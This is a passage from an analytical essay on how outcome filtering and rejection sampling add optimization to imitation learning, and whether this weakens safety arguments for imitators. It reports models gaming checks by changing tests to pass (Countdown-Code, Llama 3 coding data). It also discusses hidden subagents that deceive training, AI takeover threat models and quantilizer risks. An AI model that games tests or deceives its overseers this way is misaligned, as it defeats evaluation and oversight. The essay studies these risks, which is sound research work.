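We can't calculate how many nats this filter added without knowing what share of outputs got a 7. But the filter alone probably didn't cause the favorite numbers. If the base model chose evenly among the 101 integers, a number with a 70% probability has become about 71 times as likely. A filter on the base model's own outputs could do that only if it rejected at least 98.6% of the answers to that prompt and the labelers strongly preferred one number. The favorite numbers more likely came from the models that wrote the samples, or from how the fine-tuning generalized.

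Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, said the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, cloning their best outputs could have copied narrowness caused by reinforcement learning.

A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train by reinforcement learning. The newer model didn't show the preference for 97. The base, filtered and reinforcement-trained models did not rank consistently across four prompts for random numbers. The post suggests that RLHF's KL penalty keeps a model's outputs about as varied as the base model's, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty.

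One objection from commenters was that davinci was the wrong base model, because OpenAI had built both tuned models on code-davinci-002. When the researchers added that model to the comparison, their main observations held, but they no longer found a prompt where the base model was clearly the least varied. OpenAI then withdrew public access to code-davinci-002, which made further checks harder.

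The other objection was that the post measured variety one word at a time. A model can vary its wording within each sentence and still end every story at a wedding, as one model did after too much reinforcement learning. The commenter who made this point had found that text-davinci-003 wrote much less varied poetry than text-davinci-002 and kept rhyming after being told not to. Which model looks more collapsed therefore depends on the task and the measure. The case shows that a model can become very narrow without direct reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that the filter caused the narrowing.

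### One procedure under two names at Meta

Most developers use the name "rejection sampling" for filtering a model's outputs and fine-tuning on what passes. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes five successive versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until version 4, Meta used only rejection sampling, with a reward model choosing the best of K answers to each prompt. After that, it also ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the fine-tuned model.

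Meta plots the best reward among up to 100 samples, but its description of the procedure doesn't give K, the number of samples it actually chose from. Selection would add 1.40 nats per round if K were 10 and 3.62 if K were 100.

Even if K were known, these figures would assume that Meta sampled from the model's own probabilities. Meta found that when it drew between 10 and 100 answers from an RLHF version, the best temperature was 1.2 to 1.3. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely answers more common among the candidates, so an answer can become more than K times as likely as it was under the model. Meta also trained the smaller Llama 2 models on answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, so best-of-K describes how far the data moved from the large model rather than from the small ones.

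According to Meta's own reward models, the chat model had overtaken ChatGPT on both helpfulness and harmlessness after version 3, without PPO. Because similar reward models had also selected its training data, Meta repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. The advantage was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Meta also compared its reward models with a more general one to check whether they were drifting away from human preferences, and found no sign of it.

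Version 3 struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming lines, although nobody had selected against this ability. Meta had trained it only on samples from version 2, and the problem went away when later versions also trained on the best samples from all earlier ones. The report gives no figures, but one would expect this kind of loss if each round keeps only part of the previous model's range.

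*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically drew between 10 and 30 answers per prompt and kept the one its reward model scored highest. This selection adds between 1.40 and 2.43 nats if the answers come from the model's own distribution and few of them repeat. Meta ran six rounds, each with fresh samples from the latest models. If the reward model had never changed and each model had copied the selected answers perfectly, the six rounds would have added between 12.8 and 19.4 nats in total.

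The real total could be very different. Meta collected new preference data in every round, and each round also included direct preference optimization, which has its own effect on the model. The selected answers were only part of the training data. They made up 18.8% of the multilingual data, for example, and most of the rest was translated reasoning problems and material from other language tasks.

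Meta then applied a second filter, which counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it the maximum score. The two scores often disagreed, so accepting either one kept more than a quarter of the examples. The filter can therefore make an example at most 4 times as common in the dataset, or 120 times when combined with best-of-30 selection.

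Meta's 2023 report calls rejection sampling one of two "RL algorithms". Its 2024 report calls the stage that trains on rejection-sampled answers "supervised finetuning", and notes that a model wrote many of the training targets. The selection step was the same in both, so the change of name does not show that Meta had moved away from reinforcement learning.

#### What Meta's code filters changed

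An earlier Llama model graded coding answers, giving one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only the answers that earned both points. Benchmark performance fell at first because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. In response, Meta revised answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

Meta used a different filter for about a million synthetic coding dialogues. Llama 3 wrote a solution and its own tests, and could try again if the solution failed. Meta added only dialogues that passed every check to the training set. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected, which Meta took as a sign that the model was learning from the feedback. But after a failure the model could repair the program or change the test to fit it, and the 20% figure doesn't separate the two. Changing a test is sometimes right, since the model's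 tests can be wrong, but some models in Countdown-Code cheated this way. A filter that checks only for a pass would keep both the legitimate corrections and the cheating.

### The filtered stage of DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores before and after its filtered fine-tuning stage, which few developers do. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then trained it by reinforcement learning. It sampled several answers per prompt from that model and kept about 600,000, dropping those that were incorrect, mixed languages or had hard-to-read reasoning. It then added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing, translation and software engineering, and fine-tuned on the combined set. A second round of reinforcement learning produced the final model.

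| Benchmark | Before the filtered stage | After it | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

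The largest gain at the filtered stage was in code editing, and it probably came mostly from examples that didn't go through the correctness filter. DeepSeek attributes both that gain and the one in user preference to those examples. The mathematics score, which is closer to what the filter selected for, rose by 4 points, or about one problem in a contest of 30. Nobody reports a version trained on the same number of unfiltered answers, so even that gain could come from the extra training.

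The report doesn't give the number of answers per prompt or the share that passed. If the sampling model solved every training problem as often as it solved AIME problems, keeping the correct answers would add 0.30 nats. If only a tenth of its answers were correct, keeping them would add 2.30 nats.

In its reinforcement learning, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they are prone to reward hacking in long training runs, and it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second round. For the filtered stage, however, it accepted some data that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had graded against a reference answer. Filtering once with this judge is less risky than using it throughout reinforcement learning, because the model has no chance to adapt to the judge's mistakes, but any wrong answer the judge accepts still becomes a demonstration.

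### Pass rates in recent reports

Several 2026 papers give enough detail to calculate how many nats of optimization one filtering stage adds, though most describe research models rather than widely used products. The calculation uses all attempts as the base distribution and assumes the filter only removes failures.

*Marathoner* (2026) trained a model for very long tasks on successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 worked on 53,000 tasks in three software setups, and 40,820 attempts succeeded. If it made one attempt per task in each setup, the filter kept 25.7% of 159,000 attempts. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) sampled eight answers for each of 40,000 chemical reactions and kept those with the right product. Its larger model was right 85.8% of the time before filtering, so the filter removed few answers. *CacheRL* (2026),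 which studies agents that call software tools, kept the 673 of 1,527 attempts that GPT-5 rated at least 3 out of 5. *Dockerless* (2026) ranked 16,000 attempts at coding tasks with a trained verifier and kept the best 4,000.

| Stage | What scored the attempts | Share kept | Implied KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, one round | Reward model | 1 in 10 to 1 in 30 | 1.40 to 2.43 nats |
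| *Marathoner* | Task reward | 25.7% | 1.36 nats |
| *Dockerless* | Trained verifier | 25% | 1.39 nats |
| *CacheRL* | Rating by GPT-5 | 44% | 0.82 nats |
| Chemical reasoning, larger model | Correct product | 85.8% | 0.15 nats |
| *Llama 2*, one round | Reward model | 1 in K | K missing |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Rules and a model judge | Missing | Unknown |

All known figures are below the 2.30 nats of the claims-office filter, except at the top of the Llama 3 range. By this measure, a single stage of filtering usually applies light or moderate selection.

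The filter can change both the mix of tasks and the behavior on each task, so a pooled pass rate doesn't show how much the behavior changed. By the chain rule, Marathoner's 1.36 nats are the sum of these two changes. If Kimi K3 always solved a quarter of the tasks and never solved the others, the filter would only remove the hard tasks, leaving its behavior on the rest unchanged. If it solved every task a quarter of the time, the whole 1.36 nats would be a change in behavior. Pass rates for each task, which are easy to record, would show how much each change contributes.

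*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a model that writes weather reports, keeps at most two successful attempts per question to limit the change in the task mix. When more than two succeed, it ranks them by fewest execution errors, then fewest turns, then shortest length. The filter therefore selects for brevity as well as correctness on the easier questions.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which trains models to control machines in the physical world, samples four answers per question and favors questions where the answers that survive filtering agree. This is meant to screen out lucky guesses, but it also favors questions the model already answers consistently. Here too, only the developers could provide the share of the data kept.

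#### Two useful comparisons

*Dockerless* fine-tuned the same model separately on all 16,000 attempts, the best 4,000 and a random 4,000. Reports on deployed models lack this comparison.

| Training data | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16,000 | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| Random 4,000 | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| Best 4,000 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |

On the three coding benchmarks in the columns, training on all the data did no better than the original model, and training on the filtered data scored between 2.4 and 3.4 points higher than training on a random sample of the same size. The second comparison separates the effect of selection from the effect of having less data. A developer could repeat this test on a commercial model with one extra fine-tuning run.

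In *CacheRL*, adding the 673 selected attempts to 3,689 earlier ones raised the score on held-out tasks from 0.432 to 0.607. But training on the selected attempts alone cut the agent's rate of tool use from 83% to 52%. The researchers noticed this drop, which a pass rate would not reveal, because they counted tool calls as well as measuring quality. The selected attempts averaged only 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the earlier data. The quality rating may not have caused this difference, because the researchers had already limited the pool to attempts with at most five calls.

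### Imitating models that reinforcement learning has shaped

In many current pipelines, the filter adds little optimization compared with the process that produced the samples. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a separate expert model for each field by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then used rejection sampling to select the experts' good answers and trained the final model on them. The paper's account of this stage doesn't give the pass rate, which would measure only how far filtering moved the data from the experts' unfiltered output. The experts themselves could be much further from the original model after reinforcement learning.

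*MintAct* (2026) does much the same for agents that operate phones, computers and websites. It trains one specialist per field by reinforcement learning, has a model judge their attempts, and fine-tunes a single model on the successes. The specialists made one pass over their tasks, or four for tasks with visual tools. The filter kept about 37,800 attempts for phones and 7,000 for websites, but the paper doesn't give the number of tasks for comparison. Training then gave each field equal weight, so an average website attempt counted 5.4 times as much as a phone attempt. This weighting changes what the final model imitates, even though it isn't based on outcomes.

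*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also trains specialists by reinforcement learning, but replaces a later stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for them. This stage combines the specialists without an outcome filter, though they still carry the effects of the rewards that trained them.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) goes further and deliberately omits the filter. Three of its models go through supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, and in the main phase of that fine-tuning the developers kept every attempt, right or wrong, so filtering added zero nats. But most of the attempts came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a product of the pipeline just described. An auditor who looked only for filtering would miss that the model is imitating a heavily optimized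 system. The developers also audit their largest model's successful test runs for reward hacking, which checks its behavior without needing to know which stage caused it.

Better reporting would make these histories easier to trace. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the literature doesn't document well how developers choose prompts and reward models for rejection sampling, or where they place it among other training stages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, describes using a language model for "rigorous" filtering of generated fine-tuning questions and lists the criteria as format, intent and consistent reasoning, but that description doesn't include the share of questions kept.

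### Pictures that users chose to enlarge

Some selection enters training data without a developer asking for it. The enlarged Midjourney pictures in JourneyDB are one example. Ferbach and colleagues point out that a public interface to Stable Diffusion 2.1, another image generator, also offers users four pictures to choose from. Choosing one from each set of four adds at most 1.39 nats.

That limit assumes that users enlarge an image from every set. In practice, users can abandon a set and try again, and a dataset of enlarged images doesn't show how often they did. If they enlarged one image from only one set in five, the dataset would contain one in 20 of the images generated, and the limit would be 3.00 nats.

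Developers can also inherit other people's preferences through a reward model. The ratings behind LAION-Aesthetics came from people who judged generated pictures in the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions collection. A company that trains on LAION-Aesthetics is selecting images by the preferences of raters it didn't hire, though it may describe the data only as images from the web.

DeepSeek trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and didn't deliberately add synthetic data at the end of pretraining. But it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had tuned its chat models to human preferences, and people who post a chatbot's answer have often chosen one they liked. Measuring R1's divergence from this base model would therefore miss whatever selection OpenAI and its users had already contributed.

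## Does light filtering preserve the safety argument for imitation?

The main argument that imitating people is safe concerns a system that copies their behavior without filtering it. Cohen and Hutter published the argument in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, and their paper doesn't discuss discarding the attempts that went badly. We can check whether filtered imitation is as safe by adding a filter to the argument and seeing which steps still hold.

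### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control.
3. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

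Cohen and Hutter add that training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, and that this is a safe target. Anyone who predicts extinction from such a system therefore needs an unusually careful argument. This reasoning doesn't rule out smaller harms, since a system that commits fraud could be imitating some people very well.

### Copying people who plan

In the forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argued that because people make decisions partly by planning, a flexible model trained to copy those decisions should learn a similar planning process, but probably not an identical one. A person might look only a few years ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, while the model learns to plan without these limits. Such a model might seek power as a means to its ends. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and noted that small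 errors in copying might be harmless.

Cohen and Hutter reply that an unlimited planner would predict human behavior badly. Someone may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but nobody takes over the world to make sure the wording is right. A model could plan like a person in most situations and optimally in a few special ones, but that would be a complicated explanation of the recordings, so a good predictor should give it little weight.

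This reply is strong for a fully trained, accurate imitator but weaker for a network partway through training, which might learn to plan before it learns the limits people put on their plans.

### Goals hidden inside the imitator

Other objections concern a goal-directed process, or subagent, that arises inside the imitator. In the version based on a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, the subagent imitates people during training so that training won't change it, and pursues its own goal once the system is in use.

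Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, the training data never shows the network's outputs affecting the outside world, so it gives a subagent no reason to treat that world as something it can influence. Second, the subagent's only useful job in training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating, so training should replace it with something simpler that always approves. They put less weight on the second reply because it depends on how the network is built.

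They also answer an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, that any system able to simulate human planning contains a planner that could act on its own. They reply that a planning routine only outputs a plan, which nothing in the imitator has to carry out. Similarly, a model that continues a story about an AI taking over the world would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that works.

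Paul Christiano objects that a predictor might take seriously the possibility that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will insert well-timed "mistakes" to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler explanation, without those beings, fits the same data.

### Powers that no person has had

In a comment on a forum copy of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett agrees that imitation is probably safe but calls the argument weak. He argues that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, which is little evidence of what people would do if they could. There are no recordings of a person with the powers an advanced AI might have.

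Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that few people would pursue that much power. Grilo argued that someone given $10 million would rather invest it safely than risk it for $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this caution. Barnett answered that plenty of people want wealth and power, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% wanted to take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. Barnett thinks imitators are safe because they won't have extraordinary powers, and that their human motives are a much less certain protection.

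Barnett's objection weakens the first step more than the second. Both commenters expect that the vast majority of people would not want extinction, though Barnett stresses that this is an extrapolation. The argument is therefore better evidence against extinction than against a takeover.

Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, objected that some people do want mass death and that copying them would be dangerous. Grilo thought such people were unlikely to train the most powerful models. Still, Miller's objection shows that the argument depends on whom the developer copies, and an outcome filter is one way to make that choice.

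### Which steps a filter changes

If the claims office keeps the best half of its attempts, the first step of the safety argument still holds, because nobody in the recordings took control of humanity and filtering can't add an attempt in which someone did.

The second step changes only slightly. If 1 attempt in 10,000 came from someone who would accept extinction, the filter could raise that share to at most 1 in 5,000.

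The third and fourth steps concern how closely the system resembles a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) write in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that someone who runs an imitator probably wants events to unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator in charge. A developer who filters demonstrations wants events to go better than that.

We can measure the difference by how easily a judge could detect the filter. Suppose the judge sees one attempt, which is equally likely to come from the workers or from a perfect copy of the best half of their attempts, and knows the score that separates the halves. The judge's best guess would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for an unfiltered copy and 95% for a copy of the best tenth. Ten attempts in a row by the copy of the best half would all land in the top half, while ten random attempts by workers would do so about once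 in 1,000 tries.

So the filter weakens the claim that the system is hard to tell from a person. But that resemblance was never enough to make the system safe. If a system copied an average worker 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1%, a judge who saw a single attempt would correctly guess whether it came from the system or the worker at most 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

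Cohen and colleagues prove a related result about total variation distance, which is twice the judge's advantage over guessing. If an agent maximizes a score within a limit on this distance, it makes only score-optimal actions more likely, even if the base distribution is a perfect copy of trustworthy people. The best-half filter produces a distance of 0.5. An agent with that limit could take the best-scoring action about half the time, however rarely people took it. The filter can't do this, because it at most doubles the probability of anything.

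### The case that little changes

Cohen and Hutter conclude that the risk is small, and doubling it by keeping only the best half of attempts would usually still leave it small. A real person also made every attempt that survives the filter, so a perfect copy of the best half would resemble a person who consistently performs well.

A filter can also lower the risk. It multiplies the probability of any event by the pass rate of attempts with that event, divided by the pass rate of all attempts. Suppose the filter keeps the best half of attempts, 1 attempt in 10,000 accidentally deletes a client's file, and only 10% of those attempts pass because of the delay. The filter then multiplies the rate of deletions by 0.1/0.5, reducing it to 1 in 50,000.

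*OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark that simulates the damage robots do, provides some evidence for this. Robot policies completed tasks safely much more often when trained on demonstrations filtered to limit damage. However, that filter measured the harm directly. Filtering for speed would reduce damage only if damaging attempts tended to be slow.

Most of Cohen and Hutter's replies also hold after one light filter. The developer applies it before training, so the network's outputs still don't affect its data. The remaining recordings still contain plenty of evidence against Krueger's unlimited planner. If the average attempt has 10 steps that a perfect planner would have avoided, and the average attempt in the best half has 7, the 500 attempts that remain would contain 3,500 such steps.

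### The case that much changes

The limit of doubling applies to the people in the recordings, but the learned model can behave differently from them in new situations. Cohen and Hutter call a model that plans like a person until some special occasion and optimally afterward "curiously cumbersome". Cohen and colleagues' theorem about novel situations relies on this kind of model. The two papers are compatible because the switch to optimal planning can be rare in ordinary samples from the imitator and still be available to an optimizer.

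Filtering the imitator's own attempts searches over its mistakes, which filtering human recordings once does not do. It also undermines the reply about hidden subagents. If the developer lets the model act, keeps the attempts with the best results and trains on them, the model's outputs affect what it later learns, and its training data shows which of its actions had useful effects. A subagent that got its attempts past the filter could influence its own later training, which it couldn't do when all the examples came from people.

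A light filter becomes a heavy one if the developer repeats it over many rounds or applies it at every step. Filtering at every step also removes the clumsy actions that count as evidence that the demonstrator isn't an unlimited planner. Cohen and Hutter doubt that anyone could build a dataset of only optimally planned actions, because people generally can't recognize them. Repeated filtering by outcome moves the data toward such a dataset without anyone having to recognize those actions, though one pass that keeps the best half leaves the data far from optimal.

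*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, agrees that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they copy mostly aren't. In the comments, the author imagines millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To keep making discoveries, the models would need a rule for deciding which new ideas to learn from. The author argues that this rule would have to favor ideas that work, and that the influence of the original human text would fade until everything came from the rule.

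A commenter objected that people also choose ideas by their results, yet social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless, so good imitators might also avoid it. The thought experiment also assumes that no new human data enters the box. As Ferbach and colleagues proved for image generators, mixing enough original data into every round can permanently limit the drift. But the direction of the argument seems right for a developer who repeatedly trains only on successes.

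The score used for filtering matters as well. Countdown-Code's filter was very light and still let through the cheating that later training amplified. For a takeover, the worrying scores are those that reward power, such as profit. If Barnett is right that at least 10% of people would take enormous wealth without consent, and if this willingness helps them earn more, keeping only the most profitable tenth could select only such people. Grilo's reply relies on people's ordinary caution about risk, but a filter on profit would also favor people who took large risks and won.

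These differences could matter to regulators. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Cohen and Hutter want lighter rules for imitation learners. A company that repeatedly trained a model on the most successful of its own year-long projects could describe this as imitation, since the model would be trained only to predict recorded actions. But selecting those projects would favor whatever long-term planning had made them succeed.

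### Does more power always bring more danger?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn argues that a quantilizer has little advantage over the generative model it samples from, because its power and danger increase together. One sample from a model of good people is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. Taking many samples and keeping the best makes both more likely.

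Jermyn describes two dangers. The model may imitate more capable people, such as a biologist who invents a valuable technology that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Or it may imitate something that isn't a person, such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

Under the quantilizer's bound, neither success nor catastrophe can become more than 1/q times as likely, but they needn't both increase by that much. Suppose people succeed at a task in 10% of attempts, 1 attempt in a million is catastrophic, and a filter keeps the best half of attempts, including every success. The filter then doubles the success rate to 20%, while the risk of catastrophe depends on what fraction of the catastrophic attempts pass the filter.

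| Share of catastrophic attempts that pass | Risk after keeping the best half |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 10% | 1 in 5 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100% | 1 in 500,000 |

Danger therefore increases with power only if catastrophic attempts score better than average, so Jermyn's claim is too strong in general. It is closer to the truth for tasks that people rarely manage. If people succeed once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer needs q = 1/5,000 to succeed half the time, and the bound then allows the catastrophe in up to 1 attempt in 200. The actual risk might be much lower, but a developer would have trouble showing this, because a few thousand recordings would probably not contain a single catastrophe to score.

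A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the models they sample from. The commenter also thought an unsafe base distribution was a bigger problem than the statistical tradeoff. The second point fits Jermyn's second danger, because a model of human text might behave like a deceptive AI posing as a biologist, which people never do.

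Another commenter suggested asking only for the work of a fairly good biologist and adding the model's outputs to its training data, so that what counts as fairly good work gradually improves. Jermyn still worried that a gradual path could lead from an ordinary person to a very dangerous model. The density ratio supports this worry, since 20 rounds that each double a behavior's probability make it about a million times as likely.

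### Other ways to handle bad demonstrators

Plain imitation copies people's faults, so developers have good reason to imitate some people more than others. They can choose whom to favor without ranking attempts by outcome, but other ways of choosing also add optimization.

**Selecting by training or conduct.** The claims office could copy only workers who had passed a course on checking receipts, however many claims they closed. *OopsieVerse* tested something similar. People controlled robots with or without live feedback about damage, and policies trained only on the demonstrations with feedback completed tasks safely much more often. If half of the demonstrations have feedback, keeping only those adds at most 0.69 nats of optimization. The operators may also have changed how they worked to avoid damage, and this figure doesn't separate that change from other differences between the two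 groups. Selecting by credentials can also indirectly favor high outcome scores, for example if the office promotes its fastest workers and then copies only senior staff.

A filter can check how an attempt succeeded as well as whether it did. *DiscoDemo* (2026) generates robot demonstrations by reinforcement learning and rejects successful attempts that break safety rules, such as a ban on certain kinds of contact. It can also change the reward to discourage unsafe contact during the reinforcement learning. Rejection reduced unsafe contact more than changing the reward did, and using both reduced forbidden contact the most. On one of the two tasks, however, using both moved a container out of place more than rejection alone did, because the changed reward focused on forbidden contact.

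The changed reward also raised the share of successful attempts that passed the safety check, from 31% to 50% on one task and from 24% to 46% on the other. The optimization added by the check therefore fell from 1.17 to 0.69 nats on the first task and from 1.43 to 0.78 on the second. Some of the optimization had moved into the reinforcement learning, so the total didn't necessarily fall.

Some methods keep failures and label them. Korbak and colleagues' conditional training keeps all the text and marks it as good or bad. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) describes SafeDICE, which uses demonstrations labeled as undesirable to steer a policy away from unsafe behavior. SafeDICE needs explicit labels and a record of every action, and it can't adapt after training. *OSIL* (2026) also learns about safety from undesirable demonstrations.

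Labeling removes nothing from the data, so it adds no selection until someone asks the trained model for good behavior. If a tenth of the attempts are labeled "best tenth", a model that has learned the labels perfectly produces the same distribution when prompted with that label as a top-tenth filter would. A commenter on Jermyn's post noted that a model trained on data with rewards becomes a quantilizer when asked for rewards in the top 5%. Asking for the top 5% adds 3.00 nats.

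This table compares the options in the claims office, assuming perfect copying.

| Rule | Attempts in training | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio | Attempts that skip receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half by claims closed | 500 | 0.69 | 2 | At most 40% |
| Best tenth by claims closed | 100 | 2.30 | 10 | 60% |
| Half the workers, chosen by training | 500 | At most 0.69 | 2 | At most 40% |
| Only attempts that open receipts | 800 | 0.22 | 1.25 | None |
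| Best tenth, then only those that open receipts | 40 | 3.22 | 25 | None |
| Label everything, then ask for the best tenth | 1,000 | 2.30 | 10 | 60% |

Reviewing receipts alone removes the known fault with very little optimization. Reviewing them after the speed filter also removes it, but the two filters together add more optimization than the speed filter alone. A fault that the reviewers don't look for, such as approving claims without reading them, could then become 25 times as common. An office that wants careful work can avoid most of this by reviewing every attempt and not ranking attempts by speed.
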